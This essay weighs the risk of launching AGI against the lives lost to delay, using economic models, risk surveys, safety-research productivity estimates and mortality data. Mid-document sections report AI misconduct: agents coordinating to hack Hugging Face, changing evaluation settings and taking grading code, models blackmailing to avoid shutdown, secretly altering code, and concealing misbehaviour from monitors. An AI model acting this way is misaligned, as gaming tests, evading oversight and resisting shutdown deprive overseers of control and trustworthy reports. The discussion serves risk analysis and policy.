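Infinite wealth adds little when γ is 2 or more, because there is then a limit to how good life can get. If γ is 2 and death is worth 0, a year in today's America is worth 6 by Jones's figures, and a year with infinite wealth is worth 7. That gain doesn't justify a large risk of death, especially since ordinary growth would provide much of it anyway.

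Halving the death rate has a far larger effect. A longer life directly compensates people for the risk of dying early, and its value does not shrink as they get richer. In slides from 2025, Jones noted that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and concluded that it is "Just total risk that matters". He also wondered whether entrepreneurs might be less risk averse than other people. If so, a government that served everyone would be wrong to accept as much risk as they do.

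These limits show when adopting AI is better than never adopting it, but not when it is best to adopt it. Jones acknowledges that delaying until the risk is lower may be better, and Houlden's forum post *The AI Dilemma* extends his model partly to allow for this. The limits do set a minimum wait, however. If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, a government that expects AI to bring only faster growth and has a γ of 2 must wait at least 13 years for the risk to fall to 4.9 per cent. With a γ of 3, it must wait at least 22 years. If AI would also halve the death rate, neither government has a minimum wait, though both might still gain by waiting. The case for an early launch therefore depends much more on AI lowering the death rate than on faster growth.

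Jones also finds that caring more about the future can make a planner accept more risk. If γ is 2 and AI would bring infinite wealth, discounting the future much less lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when AI brings no medical progress, but raises it from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent when AI halves the death rate. With a lower death rate, all later generations would live longer too, and since births continue at the same rate, more people would be alive at any time. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles the length of their lives. A planner who counted everyone equally would then accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

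That result assumes that the planner must adopt AI now or never, so it is a weaker argument against waiting 29 years to protect future generations than it looks. People born in 2200 would get the same longer life whether AI launched in 2026 or 2055. Jones's model, like Bostrom's, also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than his figures suggest.

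### Spreading AI gradually

Both Jones's fuller model and Bostrom's have a single moment of decision. A government could instead allow AI into a few parts of the economy and let it spread as people learned whether it was safe. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) calculates how fast it should spread. In the paper's model, each industry can replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. If the new technology proves disastrous, half of the industries that adopted it cannot go back to the old one.

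Suppose a new technology has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years to appear on average. If none appears, the government becomes more optimistic, putting the chance that one is still to come at about 8 per cent after 20 years and about 3 per cent after 40. It allows the technology first in the industries where it could do least damage, and in the more dangerous ones later. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, the government should take about 40 years to allow the new one everywhere.

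If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster improvement can justify slower adoption. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so a disaster gets worse faster. And when a technology improves almost as fast as people discount the future, they lose little by waiting, because the benefits will be larger when they come. The result applies only when a disaster would do more harm than the technology does good. If the possible damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt faster.

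The figures of 40 and 60 years are poor guides to AGI. The worst disaster in the example costs an industry five times its output, which falls far short of extinction. The technology must also improve more slowly than the 4 per cent a year at which people discount the future, so the model cannot accommodate the 10 per cent growth that Jones imagines. The model also assumes that the government learns equally fast however few industries use the technology, but twenty years without a disaster would reveal much less about a superintelligence that nobody had built than about a system that some people were already using. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people more, which could justify experiments in a few industries, and that adoption could be faster if other rules prevented misuse.

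Acemoglu and Lensman's advice about which industries should adopt first is more useful. Private firms ignore some of the harm they might do to others, so they adopt dangerous technology too early. A single tax on every industry would slow them all down, but it could not make the most dangerous industries wait longest if firms in those industries also had the least to lose from the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough, and leaving the others free to use it. A world government could allow AI in drug research long before it allowed AI to control weapons or power grids. That would reduce deaths during a delay, as long as AI that was safe enough to allow could also find cures.

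### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People can learn about AI by waiting or by using it. Waiting postpones the benefits, while a larger or more widely used system may do irreversible harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both ways of learning in a model of a government that regulates a firm. The firm may know more about the technology than the government does, and it may also care too little about harm to others or gain too much from success.

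They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up the technology at each date. The government sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the project itself with the information it has, and revises its planned later caps as it learns more. The firm may not exceed the cap but faces no penalty for staying below it. Amodei's proposed limits on capability are similar.

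Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case than the cap, whatever the firm knows and however strong its bias. If the firm knows no more than the government, the cap gives the government the result it would have chosen. If the firm knows more and decides to go slower, the government should welcome the delay, because even a firm that is too eager has found a reason for caution. Under their assumptions, the cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that the government would never have reason to abandon later. This matters because a firm that expected the rules to change could adjust its behaviour to influence them.

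The result still holds if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, for instance through safety research. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that large-scale use does not speed this up and may slow it down. A government that believed this would have a further reason to hold back at first. Bostrom assumes almost the reverse. He expects safety progress to be fastest once AGI exists, although he also wants that work to happen before wide deployment.

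For a government that is unsure of the launch risk, an adaptive limit is better than a date fixed in advance. But Koh and Sanguanmoo do not estimate how fast AI should advance, and the government would still need its own view of the dangers and benefits to set the limit. Their proof also assumes that the firm and the government agree on which outcomes are better, even if they disagree about how much better. A reckless firm could meet this assumption because it would still never prefer a catastrophe, but a misaligned AI system that had taken over the firm's research might prefer one.

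## How large the risk is and whether extra time reduces it

Bostrom's timing formula requires the launch risk today and the rate at which research reduces it, and nobody knows either number. Suppose that 0.75 per cent of people die each year, research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, and the authority counts only people now alive. The authority should launch at once if the risk is 5 per cent and wait 24 years if it is 75 per cent. The speed of research matters as much. If the risk is 20 per cent, the authority should wait 11 years when research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, but launch at once when research cuts it by only 1 per cent a year.

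### Estimates of the risk

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some were asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others were asked how likely a failure to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because failing to control AI is only one way in which AI could cause that outcome, so many respondents probably had no settled estimate. The answers are also three years old.

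Regular forecasters disagree even more. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave a 25 per cent chance in 2022 that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran the same year, forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave a median of 0.38 per cent for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while specialists gave 3 per cent. The two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. Part of the gap between these forecasts and Samotsvety's may come from the different questions, since people could survive an AI takeover. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has called an AI catastrophe less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity, because he expects engineers to build AI with safeguards that constrain its goals.

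The AI Futures Project's figure for development at full speed is far higher, at 75 per cent, but the group offered it "for the sake of example", as a conclusion outside assessors might reach, and not as its own forecast. It described itself as highly uncertain about how hard alignment is.

All of these figures are judgements. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody has ever launched AGI. The estimates also assume different things about precautions. The 75 per cent applies only if nobody slows down, while Grace's respondents were predicting what would happen after whatever precautions people took. A researcher who trusted governments to step in could therefore give a low answer and still think a launch today would be very dangerous.

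An authority that doubts the high estimates must still take them into account. If it thought 5 and 75 per cent equally likely and had to fix a date now, it should act as if the risk were 40 per cent and wait 18 years. If it gave the higher figure only one chance in six, it should still wait nearly ten years. To justify an immediate launch, LeCun would have to persuade it that the high estimates are almost certainly wrong.

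### Anthropic's ratings of its own models

Developers can at least examine the systems they have already built. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models, acting on their own, would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. They rated it "very low, but not fully negligible" for models deployed by that summer. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) kept the rating at very low for Claude Mythos Preview but put the risk higher than for earlier models. In August the company raised its rating to low, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic later explained that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

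The August report lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training data of later models or copying itself out of Anthropic's control. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic considers how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the company's safeguards would fail to prevent. It rates these in words such as "low" and "very low" rather than numbers.

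Much of the reasoning depends on the claim that current models have little ability to evade oversight on purpose. Anthropic's monitoring found no serious misalignment, but this is reassuring only if that claim is true, because the monitoring would then probably have revealed any that existed.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now and agrees with the low risk rating, but he doubts that Anthropic would notice if something went wrong. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

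An earlier rating had an even weaker basis. In February, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development to be very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, said in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

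Even a perfect report of this kind would not estimate the risk of launching AGI, because it assesses models that already exist. The August report covers models that existed by 15 July, including one that Anthropic does not plan to release. Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent in 2023, and was an author of the 2025 report. His estimate is consistent with the report because the report was about models too weak to take over, while his estimate was about models that might be strong enough.

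### The attack on Hugging Face

In the best known of the cybersecurity incidents, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to do so mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

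OpenAI said that five agents also built on the work of others to run commands on its research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The company called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate and that the attack was foreseeable.

Hundreds of agents cooperated against their developer's wishes without any apparent plan to take over. This is only weak evidence for the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which an AI pursues strange goals of its own, but much stronger evidence that agents can do serious damage while trying to maximise a score. Mowshowitz considers most of the harm at OpenAI incidental, including the damage to its training process, and criticises Anthropic for focusing on harm that models intend.

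The incident also makes every other estimate less reliable. Developers learn how dangerous a model is largely by testing it, and these agents had found a way to alter the tests.

### Whether safety research is working

Some recent research has been encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models then misbehaved about zero percent of the time on a test built from fictional dilemmas, although the training looked quite different from the test. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score too, but not its behaviour in separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the score would have wrongly thought the direct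 training had worked.

Success like this may be unusual. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in an update on its interpretability team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This deserves more weight than one good result on older models because it describes what usually happens and comes from a company with an incentive to report success.

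A year after reporting that some leading models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four more kinds of failure. Agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later results, and coached whistleblowers. All of this happened in high-stakes simulations, so it is poor evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

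Researchers are learning from this work, but we can't tell from these findings how much a month of it reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The launch risk can rise even when safety research succeeds, if each new model adds more danger than the research removes. A world government could prevent that by holding models at one level of capability while the research continued.

### How productive the research has to be

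In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how much research would have to achieve for a government to keep the risk of catastrophe within a monthly limit without any stage of AI development arriving more than a year late. Gan includes the deadline because a rival could otherwise catch up. A world government would have no rivals, but it might still set a deadline to limit the number of people who die waiting.

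Gan borrows the AI Futures Project's example, in which AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to beating top experts. A laboratory normally spends 50 per cent of its computing power on making models more capable, 5 per cent on safety research and 45 per cent on serving customers. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of catastrophe per month, is

[h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S),

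where F is the capability of the best model and Ḟ is the speed at which capability rises. The term h(F) is the danger of having such a model for a month, and k(F) is the danger of each step towards a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Whenever S grows by ln 2, both dangers halve.

Gan limits the danger from the whole industry to just under 5 per cent a month. If researchers had learned nothing about safety, the danger of merely having the final model would be 57 times that limit, so they must halve it about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, a laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. It has 30 months, which is the 18 that development takes anyway plus the permitted year of delay. If research is less than about 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the limit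 on danger and the limit on delay.

That calculation sets aside no computing power for building the final model, so 0.57 is necessary but may not be enough. Gan shows that 0.69 is enough if the laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research, then develops its models on the original schedule, one year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so work that once took half of it takes only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. When research is 0.69 times as productive as assumed, the total risk of catastrophe under this policy is 8 per cent. At full speed it is 75 per cent even with fully productive research, and would be higher at 0.69. We don't yet know whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69.

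The plan would leave customers without AI services for 30 months, and those customers would presumably include scientists looking for cures. If research was as productive as Gan assumes, a less disruptive version with seven and a half months of initial research would also leave a risk of 8 per cent, and the laboratory could keep serving customers while development resumed. The monthly limit alone offers little protection, because staying exactly at it for 30 months would add up to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe.

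These percentages are much less exact than they look. Both the 75 per cent figure and the productivity of research come from the AI Futures Project's imaginary assessors. The assessors expect a cap on risk to lower the 75 per cent to 40. Gan treats that fall as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Nobody has observed this rate. Gan describes the results as what the assessors' judgments imply, not as estimates.

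Gan's reduction of 8.3 per cent a month comes to 64 per cent a year, while many of Bostrom's examples use 10 per cent a year. If Gan's figure were right, the authority that started from a 20 per cent risk would have to wait a little over three years instead of 11. If Bostrom's were right, research would be about a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, and getting the final model below the limit would take at least 14 years even with all computing power devoted to safety.

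The thresholds depend much less on the launch risk. Gan repeated the calculation with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 per cent and got thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 each time, because the limit became stricter in proportion. Someone who rejects the 75 per cent figure can therefore still use the result, as long as they want to reduce a smaller risk by the same proportion.

Some of the reduction in risk does not require delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, while models improve on their usual schedule. In the same example, this cuts the risk from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if it starts lower. An authority should therefore not credit a pause with everything that safety research achieves during it.

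### Pausing early or late

Gan's results are also relevant to Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and pause once it exists. The risk falls from 75 to 15 per cent if a laboratory pauses for 12 months as soon as AI can automate coding, and moves its capabilities researchers' computing power to safety research. Starting the pause later does not lower the risk any further, because the earlier stages are left unprotected and the model that the laboratory keeps running during the pause is more dangerous.

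Bostrom's reason for waiting is that researchers learn more from stronger models. Lessons from weaker ones may also stop applying. Gan tests both possibilities.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
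| Three times higher | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both are true, and then by only about three points. An authority unsure of the best moment would lose little by pausing early. But Bostrom's "safety windfall" may be a much larger jump than a threefold rise, so the table does not refute him. The table also starts when AI can already automate coding, so it does not support pausing years before that.

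### Computing power that piles up during a pause

Opponents of a pause often warn of an overhang, in which companies keep buying chips and thinking of better algorithms during the pause, then can use everything at once when it ends. The resulting jump in AI capabilities might be more dangerous than steady progress. The AI Futures Project, which favours slowing down, also fears that unused computing power could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. In response, it has proposed what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

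Gan tests the objection in the case least favourable to a pause, where safety research produces no new knowledge. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points. Waiting is fairly safe at that stage because the models are weak. When development resumes, the laboratory has four times as much computing power, so it moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster and spends less time with dangerous models. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory spends the year with a model that is already dangerous. Starting in month 15 raises it by 7.7 points.

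This result assumes that the danger of each step to a stronger model does not depend on how fast the laboratory takes it. People who worry about an overhang think faster steps are more dangerous, because they expect a developer in a hurry to test less and notice less. If doubling the speed of progress quadrupled the monthly danger from these steps, and the rest of Gan's example stayed the same, the pause at the start would raise the risk by about 2.7 points instead of lowering it by 4.7. Gan also assumes that the danger ends as soon as AI beats the top experts, which favours getting there quickly.

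If research achieves nothing, a steady slowdown does worse than an early pause. The risk rises by 5.4 percentage points under Gan's version of the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of computing power. It rises by 16.8 points if laboratories must do their research with models that are 21 months old, because that rule adds most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

The overhang is a serious objection to a pause that might lapse or collapse, but a much less serious one for a world government, which would still control the speed of development afterwards. In Gan's plan of learning first, the laboratory repeats the original schedule and spends its extra computing power on safety instead of catching up. If the research programme is otherwise useless, an early pause also changes the risk only slightly in either direction, whereas the risk falls by 60 points if research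 is as productive as Gan assumes.

### What researchers would have to measure

Gan says a regulator most needs to know how much safety research reduces the danger and how much of what researchers learn from one model still applies to stronger ones. The plan of learning first requires research to be at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. If half of what researchers learn no longer applies by the end, that minimum rises to 1.07 times, so the plan would fail even if Gan's assumption about productivity were correct.

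Researchers could study the size of the risk and the effect of extra time by counting smaller failures, such as agents tampering with tests or hiding what they have done, because nobody can measure either by counting catastrophes. They could develop a safety technique on one model and apply it unchanged to the next, more capable one. Outside evaluators would then record how often each model failed in situations that its developers had not seen and that the model could not distinguish from real work. Repeating this over several generations of models, with different amounts of safety research, would show how quickly the failures declined and how much of the improvement remained after each increase in capability.

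In Gan's example, a month of ordinary safety research would have to remove at least 4.8 per cent of later danger for any policy to keep both promises, and 5.8 per cent would be enough. A study could plausibly distinguish a decline of 5 per cent a month from one of 1 per cent. Showing that small failures decline at the same rate as the chance of a catastrophe would be harder. Recorded failures would also fall if a model got better at hiding its misbehaviour, so evaluators would have to show, for each new model, that they could still catch misbehaviour they had planted.

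## How many lives a delay would cost

For people now alive, delaying AGI by a year for safety research is worthwhile only if the research prevents more deaths than the delay causes. About 62 million people will probably die in the next year, but the delay would not cause all of those deaths. Some people have conditions that no medicine could treat in time, and others will die of diseases that doctors already know how to cure.

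### What people die of

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 61 million people died in 2023 (*The top 10 causes of death*, 2026). The Global Burden of Disease study puts the number at 60 million (*Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, 2025), which Our World in Data breaks down by cause in *Causes of Death*.

| Cause | Share of deaths | Deaths in 2023 |
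|---|---|---|
| Heart diseases | 32% | 19 million |
| Cancers | 18% | 11 million |
| Other noncommunicable diseases | 25% | 15 million |
| Infectious diseases | 14% | 8 million |
| Childbirth, newborn disorders and malnutrition | 4% | 2 million |
| Accidents, suicide and violence | 7% | 4 million |

These figures are partly guesswork. According to WHO's *World health statistics 2026*, most of the world's deaths have no official record with usable information about the cause. Researchers fill the gaps with surveys, statistical models and interviews with relatives of the dead.

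The average age at death was 63 in 2023, up from 47 in 1990. Among women it was 81 in high-income countries and 38 in sub-Saharan Africa, where the population is much younger and infections kill many children. To account for age at death, the study counts how many more years each person could have expected to live if death rates were as low as in the countries that do best. By that measure, the people who died in 2023 lost 1.81 billion years of life, about 30 each. Infections, childbirth, newborn disorders and malnutrition caused 17 per cent of the deaths but 31 per cent of the lost years.

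Illness also harms people during the years they live. A companion paper, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), estimates that the world lost 2.80 billion years of healthy life in 2023. Subtracting the years lost to early death leaves about a billion lost to illness and disability. Anxiety and depression account for a growing share of these, and curing either would do far more good than death counts show.

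### From an idea to a patient

If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, the cures could arrive by 2036. He survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

Before a new drug can save anyone, researchers have to find something in the body that a drug could act on, design a molecule that does so, and test it in cells and animals. These steps commonly take three to six years. Trials in people follow. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, measured how long these trials take and how many drugs pass them in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021).

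| Step | Average time | Drugs that go on to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, mainly testing safety in a few people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2, looking for signs that the drug works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3, testing it in a large group of patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 years | 91% |
| All four | 10.5 years | 8% |

On these averages, a drug that entered its first human trial today would be approved in the middle of 2037, after Amodei's ten years had ended. Manufacturers would still have to mass-produce it, and health services would have to deliver it.

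AI has already sped up the early steps of drug development. Insilico Medicine used it to choose the target for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design the molecule. In a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, the lung capacity of patients on the highest dose rose by an average of 98 millilitres in twelve weeks, while that of patients on a placebo fell by 20. The result is promising, but each of those two groups had fewer than 20 people, and twelve weeks is too short to show whether anyone lives longer. Takeda reported in December 2025 that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed with extensive computer modelling, had succeeded in Phase 3, but psoriasis is rarely fatal.

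*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of such drugs had passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate, but that only about 40 per cent of the few that had got as far as Phase 2 had passed it. If those rates held and the later steps succeeded at the usual rates, about 18 per cent of the drugs that entered trials would reach patients instead of 8 per cent. That would be a great improvement in medicine but would not cure most diseases in ten years.

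Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano explained in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021) why faster discovery might matter less than people hope. The greatest waste comes from drugs that fail in patients, so picking better drugs matters more than producing candidates quickly or cheaply. They were writing about much weaker AI, and AGI would presumably pick better drugs. But even a very intelligent system needs data about human bodies to predict what a drug will do in them, and some of those data come only from giving people drugs and waiting.

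Both sides cite the Covid vaccines. Scientists designed one of them within days of seeing the virus's genome, and most of the following year went on trials and manufacturing. Sceptics conclude that the same trials would soon hold up even hundreds of millions of artificial researchers. Amodei drew nearly the opposite lesson in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, arguing that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting the benefit takes many patients and a lot of time. The vaccines worked very well, and regulators authorised the first of them within a year.

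Amodei's argument is convincing for diseases where a good treatment shows results quickly. A drug that made tumours vanish in a month would not need a ten-year trial. The argument is less convincing for dementia, which develops over decades, and least convincing for ageing. Directly confirming that a treatment lets 60-year-olds live to 120 would take sixty years, so regulators would have to rely on indirect signs, such as blood tests, which they might misinterpret.

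Some people expect AGI to get around these obstacles by finding reliable ways to test drugs without human volunteers or by telling factory workers in real time how to make medicines faster. A world government could help by recruiting trial patients everywhere at once and approving drugs for otherwise fatal diseases on early evidence. With all of this, a few major cures within ten years seem plausible. Curing most major diseases by 2036 seems unlikely, because many of the necessary drugs would have to be in trials already.

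### Why slow trials hardly reduce the cost of delay

Even if cures take ten years to reach patients after AGI arrives, delaying AGI by a year would cause about as many deaths as it would if the cures reached patients immediately. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2030 and its cures in 2040. If the government delays AGI until 2031, the cures arrive in 2041. Nobody would die in 2030 because of the delay, since no cure would have been ready that year. The deaths would come in 2040, among people the cures would have saved if they had arrived on time.

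The same is true if cures arrive gradually. Let D be the number of people who would otherwise die each year, and let f(s) be the share of those deaths that AGI's medicine prevents s years after AGI arrives. This share starts at zero, rises as treatments spread, and levels off at a. A year's delay moves the whole curve one year later, so the number of extra deaths is

D × ∫ [f(s) − f(s − 1)] ds = D × a.

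How quickly f rises does not change the total number of deaths caused by a delay. If AGI's medicine would eventually prevent half of all deaths, a one-year delay would result in half a year's worth of additional deaths, whether the treatments take two years to spread or thirty.

Bostrom is inconsistent about this lag. He expects trials and distribution to delay any medical gains from AI systems just short of AGI. Yet in his model, the death rate drops to that of healthy young adults as soon as AGI launches. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but he gives no reason to think it would eliminate them.

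Correcting this changes his results very little. Suppose that 0.75 per cent of people die each year, research cuts the launch risk by 10 per cent a year, and the death rate stays at that level for ten years after the launch. Average life expectancy after a successful launch falls from 1,400 to 1,308 years, but the launch risk at which the government should stop waiting falls only from 6.01 to 5.97 per cent.

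The lag matters much more to the very old. An 85-year-old with a life expectancy of six more years has perhaps a one-in-five chance of living another ten. If cures took ten years to arrive, most people that age would die before they could benefit, even if AGI were launched immediately. They would therefore have less reason to want AGI soon than Bostrom's model suggests, and less to lose from a delay than people in their sixties and seventies.

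A government could also use the delay to shorten the lag between AGI and cures reaching patients. It could build factories, enrol volunteers for future trials and agree on what evidence regulators would accept. If a one-year delay shortened the lag by three months, the cures would arrive nine months late instead of twelve, and the delay would cause a quarter fewer deaths.

### Cures from narrower AI

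Fewer people would die because of a delay if medicine improved in the meantime without AGI. A year's delay would lead to roughly D × (a − b) extra deaths, where D is the number of people who now die each year, a is the share of those deaths that AGI's medicine would prevent, and b is the share that other medicine would already prevent by the time AGI's cures would have arrived. If a is 60 per cent and b is 20 per cent, the delay would lead to about 25 million extra deaths, or 40 per cent of a year's total.

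Systems that predict how proteins fold or which molecules will bind to them are very different from agents that can run a company or break into a computer network. A government could halt work on general agents and let biologists keep their specialised tools. Progress on cancer would then continue during the pause, though probably more slowly than with AGI.

Bostrom's example of a 50-year wait, during which medicine slows ageing without AGI, depends on the same point. He calculates that people would face no more risk of death over the whole wait than they do in ten years today. He thinks such breakthroughs are more likely if AGI is still decades away, so they are a doubtful reason to delay AGI that somebody could build next year.

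Relying on narrow AI has two problems. It might take a general system to automate medical research, which includes reading the literature, planning experiments and dealing with regulators, so stopping general AI could slow medicine too. Some narrow systems are also dangerous. A model that designed viral genomes as fluently as chatbots write English could help someone start a pandemic, so a careful government would also have to restrict some biological tools, including a few that might have led to cures.

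### Medicines that exist but do not reach people

A disease can keep killing people long after a cure exists, as tuberculosis does. A six-month course of inexpensive antibiotics usually cures it unless the bacteria are resistant, and these drugs have been available for decades. According to the Global Burden of Disease study, about 908,000 people without HIV died in 2023 of tuberculosis that ordinary drugs could treat, 44 per cent fewer than in 2000. Many patients live far from a clinic, are diagnosed too late or cannot finish the treatment.

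Measles killed about 144,000 people in 2023 and whooping cough 115,000, although vaccines exist for both. Our World in Data estimates that diarrhoeal diseases kill around 1,400 young children a day, and simple rehydration could save many of them. High blood pressure, which cheap pills can lower, accounts for 8.4 per cent of all the healthy life people lose.

The study attributes 1.27 billion of the 2.80 billion lost healthy years to risks that people could in principle reduce, such as high blood pressure, smoking and polluted air. Nobody could remove these risks completely. AI might help with some of them, for instance by finding a better treatment for addiction, but much of this illness persists because of poverty, habit and bad government, and better science alone would not end it.

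If AGI's cures reached people as unevenly as tuberculosis drugs do, a delay would cause far fewer deaths than the technology could prevent in theory. AGI might also make the world rich enough to pay for clinics everywhere, but that might not be enough, because the world can already afford antibiotics for tuberculosis and they still reach people unevenly.

A world government that shared new cures with everyone would also deliver existing ones, with or without AGI. Delaying AGI would then cause fewer deaths, because the people saved from tuberculosis and measles would not die waiting for it. Under today's governments, a delay would also cause fewer deaths than the number of people AGI could save, but for a much worse reason: many of those people would not get the new cures and would die even if AGI came early.

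### The break-even point

About 0.75 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year. If AGI would prevent all these deaths, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points to save more living people than would die because of it. If AGI would prevent only some of the deaths, the required reduction would be proportionally smaller.

| What AGI's medicine would achieve | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed |
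|---|---|---|
| Prevent every death | 62 million | 0.75 points |
| Prevent every death except those from accidents, suicide and violence | 57 million | 0.69 points |
| Prevent all deaths from heart disease and cancer | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| Do the same, but for only half the patients | 16 million | 0.19 points |

The required cuts are a little smaller if launching AGI is dangerous, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died from the launch anyway. At a launch risk of 20 per cent, the first figure falls from 0.75 to 0.6 percentage points.

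If the launch risk is 20 per cent and a year of research would cut it by a tenth, waiting that year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points and saves 166 million people on average. The government should then wait even if AGI would prevent every death. If the risk is only 3 per cent, the same research lowers it by 0.3 points and saves about 25 million. Waiting is then right if AGI would prevent a quarter of deaths, but wrong if it would prevent all of them. So the medical forecasts matter most when the risk is fairly low or research reduces it slowly. Someone who thinks a year of research would remove several percentage points of risk can accept Amodei's forecast in full and still want to wait.

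The share of deaths that AGI would prevent is much less certain than the number of deaths. The Global Burden of Disease study gives a range of 59 to 61 million deaths for 2023, while a reasonable person could put the share anywhere from a tenth to nearly all. People who cite the daily death toll against a pause are assuming that the share is close to 100 per cent, which would require a cure for ageing that reached almost everyone.

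### What a count of lives leaves out

The table counts each postponed death as one life saved, however long the person then lives. A woman of 88 cured of cancer may die of heart failure two years later, while a child saved from malaria may live another 70 years. Cures for single diseases would therefore give old people far fewer extra years than the number of lives saved suggests, unless researchers also found a way to slow ageing.

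The break-even point changes if we count years of life instead of lives. If AGI let everyone live as long as people can where death rates are lowest, and people now alive then had 55 years left on average, extinction would take about 460 billion years of life from them. One year's deaths take 1.81 billion years, or 0.4 per cent of that total. This is lower than the 0.75 per cent we get by counting lives, because people who die are older than average. If AGI also ended illness and disability, a year's delay would mean losing 2.80 billion healthy years, or 0.6 per cent. If it cured ageing too, the old would have as much to gain as the young, and the figure would return to about 0.75 per cent. On any of these assumptions, the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay is below one percentage point.

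Giving any weight to future generations, whom these figures leave out, would lower it further.

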